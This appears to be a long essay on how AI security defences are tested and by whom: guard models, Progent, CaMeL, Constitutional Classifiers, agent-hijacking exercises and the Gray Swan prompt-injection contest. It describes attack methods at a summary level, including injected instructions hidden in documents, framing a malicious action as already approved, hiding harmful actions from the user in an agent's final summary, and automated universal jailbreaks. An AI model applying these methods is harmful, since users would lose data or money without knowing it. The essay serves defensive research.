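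### When the test helps the defence

A test can also measure the defence wrongly, and a stronger attack won't reveal that error. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) examines guard models placed in front of another language model. When a guard blocks a prompt, the user gets a fixed refusal message, but if the guard lets the prompt through, the model behind it may still refuse because of its own safety training. Papers usually report the combined result and credit it to the guard. Testers can easily separate the two by counting how often the guard's fixed message appears.

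They did this for one guard, WildGuard, which reads only text. They placed it in front of two open-weight models that accept both images and text, and used two methods of disguising harmful requests, with 100 prompts for each combination of model and method.

| What the guard read | Prompts the guard blocked, out of 100 | Prompts the model refused itself | Guard's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
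| A harmless placeholder, because the request was in an image | 0 | All the refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The original request, before the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The setting in the last row can't occur outside a laboratory, because an attack has already failed if the defender can read the request without its disguise. But a benchmark stores both versions, and a tester can pass the undisguised one to the guard without noticing. Doing so lowered the attack success rate from 25–48% to 1%. The attack, prompts, guard and judge were unchanged, so no improvement to the attack would have exposed the mistake.

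Zhang and colleagues found the same error in their own measurements of another defence, ECSO, which describes an image in words and then answers from the description. On one model, ECSO seemed to lower the attack success rate by 63 points, but when it received only what an attacker would send, the reduction was 3 points and not statistically significant. They had predicted that giving ECSO the original request would mainly help it recognise harmful content. A separate experiment showed that most of the effect came instead from the step that writes the final answer, because ECSO was answering a different prompt from the one under attack.

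They traced the problem to the released code they had started from. It kept only one text field for each prompt, so it could not distinguish what the attacker sent from what the benchmark recorded. A widely used benchmark stores the two side by side without marking which is which. They did not find a published result that this error had inflated, and the only actual case they claim is their own. Their figures also show whether the guard or the model produced a refusal, but they don't measure how much harm the guard prevented, since the model might have refused many of the blocked prompts anyway.

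The guard has a real weakness with images. It blocked none of 100 harmful requests in images and none of 200 harmless ones, because no image ever reached it. In a test on one model, a guard that reads only text produced no refusals, while a guard that also reads images produced 99. The two still seemed about equally safe, because the total refusals were 91 and 100 out of 100. Authors who test their own defence could check for this with almost no extra work, by recording what each component receives and which one stops the attack.

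### Progent and the injury classifier

Progent is a defence whose designers' figures have so far held up. It checks each action an AI agent tries to take against a set of rules. A language model writes the rules from the user's request and can revise them as the agent reads new material, but ordinary code enforces them. Progent's designers reported that it cut the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. They also attacked the model that revises the rules, which looked like the weakest component, and measured success rates between about 0.5% and 4.2%.

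Narisetty and colleagues repeated this kind of test in June 2026 with a small open-weight agent, Qwen2.5-7B, which also wrote the rules. They combined the first eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo applications with every attacker goal, and ran the whole experiment three times. Their adaptive attack tried to get the rule-writing model to permit the malicious action by presenting it as a routine step that someone had already approved.

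| Application | Standard attack, no defence | Standard attack, Progent | Adaptive attack, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack (office chat) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace (email and calendar) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The defended figures are in the same range as the designers' own. The workspace tasks don't contribute to this result, because the small agent ignored the injected instructions there even when it had no defence. Excluding those tasks, the means are 38.7%, 6.4% and 4.0%. The differences between the two attacks are based on few cases, since AgentDojo has only nine attacker goals for banking and five for Slack. Over three runs, the adaptive attack succeeded 8 times in banking and 5 times in Slack, compared with 4 and 13 times for the other attack.

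The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, which is odd. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the polite wording meant to persuade the rule-writing model also made the agent less likely to obey. They did not run the adaptive attack on an undefended agent, the control that Carlini and colleagues recommend, which would have shown whether the attack was weak. The low figure may therefore be due as much to a weak attack as to Progent.

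They acknowledge most of the test's other limits. They tested one small model with a single attack template, and didn't use gradients or try an attack that reaches its goal through actions the rules already allow, which seems the most natural way to beat a system of rules. Their company, LaunchSafe, builds security products on the same approach, so they are not fully independent. With Progent, the agent completed 27.1% of its tasks under the standard attack, compared with 45.2% without it, and needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model. The test is more useful than another run by Progent's designers would have been, but it involved far less effort than the attacks that broke the 12 defences in 2025.

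Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory in California, had a worse experience with its own test. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues described a classifier that filtered the output of a story-writing language model and was meant to block any continuation in which someone got injured. Contractors looked for injuries that the classifier missed, some of them using a tool that helped them rewrite passages to get past it, and the researchers trained the classifier on these failures. The time contractors took to find a new failure then roughly doubled, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it.

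Later that year, Redwood published a more sober assessment of the project. The researchers had wanted a system that, as far as they could tell, never produced an injury, and they had fallen well short. They still found failures by sampling stories at random, and training on the contractors' attacks had not made these rarer. Some of the remaining failures were blatant. They said the tone of their first announcement had been too positive. Poor choices in their training process might explain the result, so they did not conclude that adversarial training can't work.

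The doubled times were accurate, but they measured resistance to the kind of attack that had supplied the training data. The researchers corrected the impression themselves within months by comparing their results with their original aim, without an outsider having to break the classifier. This is how authors would ideally behave, but it depended on the researchers having stated an ambitious aim in advance and being willing to say they had missed it.

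### Proofs and security by design

For some defences, it matters much less who runs the attack. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave a mathematical guarantee for image classifiers. The method makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, and outputs the label that the classifier gives most often. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and *p* the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label. If *p* is above one half, no alteration smaller than

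$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the output. Here Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and the size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. The reason is that a small alteration only slightly shifts the cloud of noisy copies. The old and new clouds overlap so much that a clear majority can't turn into a minority.

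With pixel values from 0 to 1, σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, the guaranteed radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. If *p* is 0.9, the radius drops to 0.64. Nobody can compute *p* exactly, so the tester uses many noisy copies to estimate a lower bound, accepting a small chance, such as one in 1,000, that the bound is wrong. The share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a large enough radius is a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas an attack gives an upper bound.

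The guarantee covers every attack within the radius, including ones that nobody has thought of. But the radius is small. An alteration of size 1.16, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, changes each value by less than 1/255. The common limit of 8/255 per value allows alterations of size up to about 12. Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs where they are possible, but noted in 2019 that the best unproved defences often had far higher estimated robustness. They also point out that a proof usually covers only a specific set of images.

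Outsiders can still check whether this way of measuring an alteration fits what real attackers do, and whether the program adds the noise that the theorem assumes. The certificate guarantees only that the label will stay the same, and the label may have been wrong to begin with.

There is no comparable proof that a language model will ignore a malicious instruction, so some designers limit what the instruction can achieve. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, in which one language model sees only the user's request and writes a small program to carry it out. A second model reads untrusted text but can't use tools. A separate interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and who may see it, and blocks actions that break the rules. If a user asks the agent to send a document to a colleague, a sentence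 hidden in the document can't add a step to the program.

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens. No injection succeeded within its threat model. CaMeL's designers also attacked it and demonstrated two side channels, which are indirect ways for information to leak. In one, an attacker triggers an error and learns something from whether the program stops. AgentDojo's fixed attacks would not have shown these weaknesses. Five of the ten designers later worked on Nasr and colleagues' attacks, so the team has the experience that Schneier looks for.

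CaMeL's guarantee depends on several assumptions. Someone has to decide which sources are trustworthy, and a wrong label defeats the protection. Narisetty and colleagues point out that FIDES, a similar system, treats data as trusted if nobody remembered to label it. Some tasks also require the agent to act on untrusted text, such as adding a meeting to the calendar if an email proposes one. CaMeL then asks the user to approve the action, and users who see many such requests may approve them without reading them. A poisoned document can also still produce a misleading summary, which CaMeL's designers explicitly do not aim to prevent.

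To test these assumptions, an outside reviewer would check the interpreter's code and the rules for labelling data, and look at what users do when the system asks for approval, rather than run another round of prompt injections. A later benchmark, AgentDyn, tested CaMeL and Progent on more open-ended tasks and found that such systems had problems setting their rules and tended to block legitimate work.

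### Do critics ask too much of authors?

Zhang, who counted attack and defence papers in May 2026, thinks that researchers judge defences more harshly than attacks. An attack paper can succeed by breaking one version of one model in favourable conditions. For example, some attacks reconstruct private training data from the updates that participants send when they train a model together, and these attacks often work best when an update comes from a single training example. A defence has to hold across many models and data sets and against attackers who adapt, while keeping the system accurate and fast. Zhang explains that defence papers implicitly make a claim about all attacks, while attack papers only have to show that one attack works.

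Part of this asymmetry is logical, and no change in reviewing would remove it, because one counterexample refutes the claim that no permitted attack succeeds. But authors can make a narrower claim, as the designers of one defence that survived the 2018 re-evaluation did. Reviewers who reject such papers for their modest numbers encourage authors to overclaim, and Zhang's complaint seems right on this point. It also seems reasonable to ask more of attack papers, since Zhang cites reviews of the field that found attackers also using weak controls and threat models chosen to suit their results.

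The counts of papers are weaker support for Zhang's case. The 16 review articles cite 787 attack papers and 563 defence papers, including duplicates, a ratio of 1.40. The ratio falls to 1.10 without one review of black-box attacks and rises to 1.92 without one on certified robustness. Zhang accepts that researchers in some areas may still need to understand how systems fail before they can protect them, but he doubts that this applies to adversarial examples, which have been studied for more than a decade.

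Authors might also object that no real attacker has unlimited time and computing power. Carlini and colleagues tell testers to imagine an "infinitely thorough" adversary, and Nasr and colleagues assumed large computing resources. Real attackers have limited budgets and often have easier options. Carlini and colleagues remark that hardly anyone has a financial motive to fool a self-driving car with an altered road sign, a common example in research.

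Nasr and colleagues reply that testers in computer security normally assume a capable attacker, so that the result reflects the strength of the defence rather than the tester's resources. They accept that a defence may rely on attacks needing a lot of computation, as encryption does. But good encryption takes more computation to break than anyone can perform, while a defence that a cluster of ordinary processors can break in 24 hours only delays attackers. Attackers can also share what they find, so only the first may need to do the search.

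That is a good answer to authors who claim that their defence is robust. It is less convincing when they claim only that their defence makes attacks take more effort, which can be useful and is something they can measure. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, PIGuard raised the typical number of queries in a successful search from 13 to 46, which could help a service that suspends accounts after 20 suspicious requests. It would do little against an attacker who can download the same filter and test attacks on it privately.

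## What have outside attackers found that developers missed?

Authors who follow every step of this procedure still choose which attacks to try. Cryptographers prefer to publish a design and give other people a reason to try to break it. In their largest recent competition, outsiders found many flaws that the designers had missed, though some took a long time to find.

### Post-quantum cryptography

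The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has chosen several standards through public competitions, including the one that Twofish entered. In 2016 it called for encryption and signature schemes that would withstand quantum computers, which could break the public-key systems in use today. Each team had to submit a complete specification and state the security property it claimed. Breaking that property had to take at least as much computation as finding a 128-bit key for AES, the current standard cipher. NIST estimated that finding such a key would take about 2<sup>143</sup> elementary operations on an ordinary computer. NIST then posted the entries for anyone to attack. Between rounds it dropped some entries and let the remaining teams repair or merge theirs.

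NIST posted 69 complete entries in 2017. In *Crypto horror stories*, Bernstein and Lange (2020) counted eight that outsiders had attacked by the end of that year, some of which broke within days. In *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, Bernstein (2023) followed up all 69. He counted an entry as broken if published attacks showed that its smallest proposed version was easier to break than AES-128, and as unbroken if the evidence was unclear.

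| Group | Entries | Known to be broken by late 2023 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All entries | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Unbroken at the end of round 1 | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Unbroken, and selected by NIST for round 2 | 28 | 10 | 36% |
| Unbroken, but not selected | 20 | 2 | 10% |

Bernstein (2023) gave the first three percentages when he announced the paper, and the last row follows from his lists. The entries NIST selected failed more often than the others. A likely reason is that cryptographers had more to gain from attacking a scheme that might become a standard, but the counts can't show this. The ten failures came from only six lines of attack, since one broke four related entries and another broke two.

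These counts give a rare measurement of how often outsiders miss a flaw. During round 1, about a year of public attack, specialists found flaws in 21 of the 33 entries now known to be broken and missed the other 12. In the earlier notation, *m* was therefore at least 12/33, or 0.36. It would be higher if any of the 36 remaining entries has an undiscovered flaw. An entry that survived round 1 had at most a 75% chance of being sound.

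Bernstein's count has limits. He judged each entry's original 2017 version, even if its designers later repaired it, and some of the breaks are estimates of how much computation an attack would need, not demonstrations. He also has a stake in the subject, since he helped design several entries and has gone to court to obtain NIST's records of the selection. But he lists the attack behind each classification, so readers can check it.

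The two best-known breaks came in 2022. Rainbow, a signature scheme first published in 2005, had reached the third round when Ward Beullens showed how to recover a secret key in an average of 53 hours on a laptop. SIKE, a method for agreeing on a secret key, uses maps between elliptic curves. NIST had advanced it to a fourth round only weeks before Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke its smallest version in about ten minutes on a single processor core. Luciano Maino and Chloe Martindale had independently found a fast attack. A follow-up attack recovered a key for a larger version in 11 seconds.

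Castryck and Decru's attack exploited extra curve points that each party has to publish for SIKE to work. It relied on a theorem from 1997, 20 years before SIKE's designers submitted their scheme. The designers and almost everyone who studied the scheme had overlooked the theorem's relevance, so a whole field can miss the same weakness for years.

A product can be insecure even if nobody has broken its specification. Bernstein writes on the cr.yp.to blog (2026) that security often fails because of software bugs that nobody could find by reading the specification. His count of the 69 entries excludes these bugs.

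### The agent-hijacking exercise of January 2025

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes one of the clearest outside tests of an AI agent, carried out by the US AI Safety Institute, later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its staff tested agents running on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been among the models most resistant to AgentDojo's attacks. The defence being tested was mainly the model's own training.

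Attackers from the institute and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), wrote new attacks against this model using a random selection of AgentDojo's office tasks, then tested them on office tasks they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded in 81% of cases, compared with 11% for the strongest of AgentDojo's existing attacks. Because the attackers had set those tasks aside, the increase can't come from tailoring the wording to particular tasks. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three applications, which they weren't designed for.

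The 11% figure came from AgentDojo, a benchmark that academics at ETH Zurich wrote, rather than from Anthropic. The exercise therefore measures the gap between old and new attacks more than the gap between insiders and outsiders. Anthropic's staff might have found the same attacks if they had tried. Still, anyone who relied on the benchmark would have thought the model much safer than it was.

The staff also fixed bugs in AgentDojo and added more serious attacker goals, including running a program from an untrusted address, copying all of a user's files and sending personalised phishing emails. They often got the agent to carry these out. Success rates varied widely between goals, which a single average did not show, and some of the most damaging goals were among the easier to achieve.

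### Constitutional Classifiers

Constitutional Classifiers are filters that Anthropic places around its models to block requests and answers about dangerous topics such as chemical weapons. The company trains them on examples that language models generate from a written list of what is and isn't allowed. Sharma, Tong and colleagues described the first outside test in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Anthropic offered rewards to invited participants for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and nobody succeeded.

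The prototype in the earlier test refused too many harmless requests for ordinary use, so Anthropic built a less strict version and opened it to the public for a week in February 2025, with eight questions. Four of the 339 participants got through all eight, and one of them used a universal jailbreak. Both the filter and the participants had changed, so it's hard to say which change mattered more.

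A year later, researchers at UK AISI reported Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against these classifiers. The attack used only whether the classifier had flagged each query. The contests had relied on people, and their thousands of hours of work provided little evidence of how the classifiers would withstand this kind of automated search.

### Protecting images

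Glaze, a tool from the University of Chicago, uses adversarial examples to protect artists. It slightly alters their pictures so that an image generator trained on them learns the wrong style. In 2024, Hönig, Rando and colleagues reported in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* that simple, freely available image processing could defeat Glaze and two similar tools. Glaze's developers responded with a new version that they said resisted the attack better. They had already warned users that a future algorithm might overcome the protection.

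The developers never promised permanent protection, and an artist may benefit from a tool that deters careless imitators. But an update does nothing for pictures already online. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial Attacks for Good* that image protection in general has this problem, because the owner can't change the alteration after releasing the picture, while attackers can keep working on it indefinitely. Their survey found that researchers still test most such tools against fixed or only weakly adaptive attackers.

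### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The largest published contest on hidden instructions is the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, which the security company Gray Swan ran over three weeks in late 2025, with prizes totalling $40,000. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models from nine companies. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded, including at least one against every model.

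The organisers wrote 41 scenarios. The agent used tools such as email or home automation in 18 of them, worked on software in 15, and operated a computer through screenshots in eight. Each scenario supplied a conversation in progress and one place where the attacker could insert text. The attacker knew which harmful action to cause, such as marking an email about an urgent deadline as read. In most scenarios the attacker also had to keep the agent's final answer from revealing that anything had gone wrong. A program checked whether the agent had taken the action, and a language model judged the answer.

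Participants could talk to a model as often as they liked, but an attack counted only if they submitted it for judging. They submitted about a quarter of their attempts. The contest website hid the models' names and listed the models in a different order for each participant, which limited any tendency to target a particular company.

Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison looks different on other measures:

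| Measure | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | about 19,600 | about 12,000 |
| Attempts that succeeded | 8.5% | 0.5% |
| Attempts that caused the harmful action, concealed or not | about 16% | 1–3% |
| Scenarios broken at least once | 37 of 37 | 13 of 37 |
| Successful attacks from the whole contest that worked when re-run | 45% | 2.5% |

The scenario counts exclude four scenarios from a preliminary round. Claude Opus 4.5 withstood 99.5% of attempts, yet attackers succeeded in more than a third of the scenarios. The main figures also look lower because attacks had to be hidden to count. When Opus carried out a harmful action, its final answer met the requirements less than a quarter of the time. Reading about a theft in the agent's summary would probably not help much once the user's money was gone.

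Successful attacks rose roughly in proportion to attempts for every model, so three weeks of work had not found all the flaws. Dziemian and colleagues also re-ran 2,679 successful attacks against all 13 models. Of these, the 44 attacks that had broken Opus worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had broken Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. A tester who develops attacks on a weak model may therefore greatly overestimate the security of a strong one.

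The contest was easier than a real attack in some ways, since real attackers would rarely see the whole conversation or know which action to aim for. It was harder in others, because attackers couldn't follow up after the agent's reply and the organisers ran each attack once, although many attacks failed when repeated on the same model. The organisers also asked companies to switch off any separate filters, and disabled extended reasoning on most models. The rates therefore describe the models rather than the finished products, and they don't measure how often people suffer such attacks.

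CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues for contests because they show what determined people can find in models that already resist known attacks. Gray Swan ran a larger contest with UK AISI earlier in 2025. Participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, and 62,000 of them, about 3%, succeeded (Gray Swan, 2025).

### SecAlign in the Arena

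Of the 13 models, only Meta's SecAlign had been built specifically as a defence against prompt injection. Attacks had succeeded in 2% of cases in its designers' own tests, and Nasr and colleagues had then reached 96%. In the Arena, the success rate per attempt against SecAlign was within the overall range of 0.5% to 8.5%. Open-weight models such as SecAlign generally did worse than Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

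These figures differ less than they seem to, because they measure different things. The designers measured the share of cases in which fixed attacks worked. Nasr and colleagues gave their attacker up to 160 attempts at each case and counted the case as a success if any attempt worked. The Arena's rate is for single attempts by people, and a successful attempt usually had to be concealed as well. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, at least one of 160 would succeed 96% of the time, so the same model can have a low rate per attempt and a very high rate per case. The Arena figure therefore doesn't confirm the designers' 2% or contradict the 96%.

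The Arena also shows why outsiders may need the designers' help. SecAlign works only if trusted and untrusted text reach it in the right format, and Meta advised Gray Swan on how to run it. Kamalika Chaudhuri and Arman Zharmagambetov, who helped design the original SecAlign, co-wrote the Arena paper. Their involvement reduces the risk that the organisers tested the defence wrongly, but it also means the test was not fully independent.

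### Success by number of attempts

Developers have begun to report how the success rate grows with repeated attempts. The rule of three assumes that every attempt has the same independent chance *p*, in which case at least one of *k* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. In practice the chance differs from case to case. Writing *p<sub>i</sub>* for the chance in case *i*, the average over cases is

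$$S_k = 1 - \mathbb{E}_i\left[(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

This is never higher than the result of using the average *p* in the simpler formula. Suppose an attack works half the time on 10% of cases and never on the rest. A single attempt then succeeds 5% of the time on average. The simpler formula gives a 40% success rate after ten attempts, but the true rate can never exceed 10%.

The next table compares that prediction with some published figures. The figures already given for Claude Opus 4.5 come from Gray Swan's test, as The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports. The others come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, which Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes. A system card is a company's description of a model and its safety tests.

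| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Prediction if all cases were alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63.0% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |

All the measured figures are lower than predicted, which suggests that some cases are much harder than others. Developers can't use the formula to predict what will happen after 100 attempts, so someone has to run the attempts. CAISI found the same pattern when it repeated attacks on five goals 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, but it would have reached nearly 100% if every attempt had had an equal and independent chance of success.

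Opus 5's figures are much lower than its predecessors', and attackers succeeded against Muse Spark, the best model from another company, 16.5% of the time within 15 attempts. But Anthropic published this comparison, and the benchmark is one test among many. Two companies' results for GPT-5.6 show how much the choice of test can affect a ranking. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI measured average success rates for indirect attacks of 3.77% on Sol, 3.32% on Terra and 2.94% on Luna, three versions of the model. Luna was the safest in that test but the least safe in Anthropic's card, where attackers succeeded 43.9% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 30.4% for Terra and 20.0% for Sol. The tests used different attacks and budgets, so both rankings may be correct, but a customer who saw only one could easily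 choose the wrong version.

Many companies still publish a single score or none. VentureBeat compared the documents for three models and found that only Anthropic, for Opus 4.6, gave attack success rates for different numbers of attempts, from 1 to 200. OpenAI and Google had also used outside testers but didn't publish such figures for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. A later VentureBeat comparison found the same difference between Anthropic and OpenAI. It also cited Anthropic's finding that attacks on an agent using a web browser succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The Arena's rates exclude such safeguards, so they may not hold for a finished product.

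Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes both an in-house test and an outside test of Beam, the company's open-weight model. The in-house test, based on AgentDojo and a similar benchmark, used one fixed attack. It succeeded in 3.1% of 949 cases on AgentDojo and 3.6% of 560 on the other benchmark. After Reflection added a short warning to the agent's instructions, the rates fell to 0.3% and zero. Reflection states that these figures don't measure resistance to attackers who adapt.

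Reflection also commissioned Gray Swan to attack Beam with Shade, an automated attacker that could make up to 200 attempts at each scenario. Single attempts rarely succeeded, but Shade found at least one successful attack in most of the prompt-injection scenarios. The two tests used different scenarios and different software around the model, so the difference in their results can't be attributed to adaptation alone. Reflection also cautions against ranking models by Shade's results, because Gray Swan had trained the prompt-injection attacker against Claude models.

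Gray Swan has continued the Arena with rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. Reflection and other AI companies are sponsoring a three-week contest with large prizes, in which people attack complete agent products instead of bare models. The contest would cover the filters and other safeguards that the first Arena left out.

### Degrees of independence

Attackers described as "independent" may be independent in some respects but not in others, depending on who chose them, paid them, decided what they could attack, gave them access, and controlled publication.

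| Test | Who chose the attackers? | Who paid? | Who set the scope? | What access did they have? | Who controlled publication? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST competition | They chose themselves | Mostly their employers or research grants | NIST and each entry's designers | Full specification | The attackers |
| Attack on Glaze | They chose themselves | Their employers | The attackers | A tool anyone could download | The attackers |
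| Hijacking exercise, 2025 | The US and UK institutes | The two governments | The US institute | A released model | The US institute |
| Prompt Injection Arena | Anyone could enter | UK AISI and AI companies | Gray Swan, with UK AISI and AI companies | Chat with unnamed models, filters off | Gray Swan, with comments from institutes and companies |
| Shade test of Beam | Reflection hired Gray Swan | Reflection | Gray Swan wrote the scenarios | Model before release | Reflection |
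| First test of Constitutional Classifiers | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Chat with the protected model | Anthropic |

The Arena is the hardest case to classify. Anthropic proposed it and made suggestions about its design, and Anthropic's models did best. The paper's co-authors include employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, but none from Google, whose model did worst. These ties call for care but aren't evidence of bias. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking, a program checked most of the harmful actions, and the models ranked in broadly the same order when the organisers re-ran the attacks. The scenarios could have a subtler influence if a company had already trained its models on similar ones. Dziemian and colleagues suspect something like this for the software scenarios, which resemble real transcripts and where attacks succeeded least often.

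Attackers paid by the tested company still have a reason to look for flaws if they earn more by succeeding, as they do with prizes and bug bounties. A consulting firm that depends on repeat business has a weaker incentive, though its reputation depends on finding flaws. Many attackers in the NIST competition had entries of their own, so they gained when a rival's entry failed. This is no problem as long as others can check the break, and many attackers published programs that anyone could run.

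What readers can conclude depends most on who controls publication. Suppose ten companies each commission a test of an equally weak filter, each test has a 20% chance of missing the weakness, and companies publish only the tests that find nothing. Readers will then see about two reports, both of which missed the weakness. This can happen even if the testers are skilled and honest, and no single report would show the problem. A company can guard against it by announcing a test in advance and promising to publish the results whatever they are.

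Contest organisers also have to decide who receives the attacks. Gray Swan gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, and gave the complete data to the US and UK institutes. CAISI says it will use its copy to improve its tests. The only attacks Gray Swan made public were 95 against Qwen that had failed on every closed model. Withholding the rest protects users while companies make repairs, but other researchers can't check most of the successes.

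### When outsiders fail

Failed attacks by outsiders should be interpreted as cautiously as the developers' own. The first-round attackers in the NIST competition had full specifications and about a year, yet they missed at least a third of the entries that were eventually broken. Most outside tests of AI systems last only days or weeks. Reports of such tests should therefore include how many hours people spent and whether they were still finding new flaws when they stopped.

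Nobody broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 24 of the 37 Arena scenarios. Opus received about 12,000 attempts in total, which would be about 320 per scenario if participants had spread them evenly. By the rule of three, 320 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to about 1% for similar attempts. Participants didn't spread their attempts evenly, so the evidence is even weaker for some scenarios.

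Limited access is a different problem, because more hours of the same testing may not make up for it. A test through a company's website is weak evidence of what someone could do with a downloaded open-weight model such as Beam. That person could use their own computers to search for an attack, with no limit on attempts, and send out only the finished text. Shade could make only 200 attempts at each scenario.

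## Does a more varied set of attackers find more?

All of Shade's attempts at a scenario came from the same program, so many of them may have failed for the same reason. A tester who can run more attempts has to choose between the same attacker and a new one, and the new one is more useful if it succeeds where the old one fails. Adversary diversity is the degree to which a set of attackers succeeds on different cases or by different methods, and it can be low even in a large set.

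### Overlap and added successes

Suppose three attackers try the same ten test cases.

| Attackers | Cases broken | Number broken |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1–6 | 6 |
| B | 1–6 | 6 |
| C | 5–9 | 5 |
| A and B | 1–6 | 6 |
| A and C | 1–9 | 9 |

B succeeds more often than C, but a tester who already has A would find no new cases by adding B and three by adding C. If the tester could run only two attackers and picked them by success rate, they would pick A and B and miss cases 7, 8 and 9.

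One way to measure this is overlap, the number of cases that both attackers break divided by the number that at least one of them breaks:

$$\text{overlap}(A, C) = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A \cup C|} = \frac{2}{9} \approx 0.22$$

For A and B, the overlap is 6/6, or 1. On average, independent attackers with the success rates of A and C would break three of the same cases and eight in total. A and C break nine in total, so attackers who complement each other can break more cases than the independent attackers in the earlier calculation of survival.

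Another measure is an attacker's added successes, the cases that no other attacker in the set breaks. With all three attackers, C adds three cases, while A and B add none because they both break cases 1 to 4. Dropping both A and B would lose those four cases. Added successes depend on the other attackers in the set, so a tester who removes one attacker has to recalculate before removing another.

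Both measures need a baseline, because many attacks involve randomness and a second run of A might also break a few new cases. If a second run typically adds three, then C's three aren't evidence that C works differently. For this reason, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack twice when they measured how much safeguards overlap.

### Estimating the flaws nobody has found

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by capture-recapture. They catch some fish, mark them and release them, and later check what share of a new catch has marks. Software engineers have borrowed the method to estimate how many faults their inspections missed, and a tester could try the same with attackers. If one team finds *n*<sub>1</sub> flaws, another finds *n*<sub>2</sub>, and *n*<sub>12</sub> of these are the same, the estimated total is

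$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{n_{12}}$$

Suppose the first team finds 20 flaws and the second finds 15, including five of the first team's. The second team found a quarter of the first team's flaws. If it also found a quarter of all flaws, there are 60 in total. Together the teams found 30 different flaws, so another 30 remain undiscovered.

This works only if the defence stays the same while both teams work, the teams don't share their findings, and someone can tell when two attacks exploit the same flaw. The teams' successes must also be independent, and all flaws must be about equally easy to find. These last two assumptions are the least realistic for attackers.

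When attackers are not independent, the formula's estimate is too low if they are similar and can be too high if they were chosen for their differences. In the ten test cases, the results from A and B give an estimate of 6 × 6 / 6 = 6 breakable cases, which would leave none to find, but C breaks three more. The results from A and C give 6 × 5 / 2 = 15, which is more than the number of cases in the set.

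Unequal difficulty can cause a larger error. A system might have 20 easy flaws, each of which a team has a 90% chance of finding, and 80 hard ones, with a 5% chance each. Two independent teams will find about 22 flaws each, of which about 16 are the same. The formula then gives a total of about 30. Since the teams have found about 28 between them, the work looks nearly finished, but about 72 flaws remain. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, which would produce this error. High overlap between similar teams is therefore weak evidence that few flaws remain, though low overlap is still a useful warning that there are many left.

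### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein blamed poor tests of image classifiers partly on a lack of variety in the attacks, since most papers relied on PGD or a weaker version of it. Their standard test from 2020, AutoAttack, combines four attacks that use different methods.

| Attack | How it searches | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with the usual loss | PGD that adjusts its own step size | Did best on classifiers that use randomness |
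| APGD with a new loss | The same search, aimed at nine wrong labels in turn | Still works when the classifier is extremely confident |
| FAB | Looks for the smallest alteration that changes the label | Can work where the gradient misleads PGD |
| Square Attack | Random search that uses only the classifier's scores | Needs no gradient |

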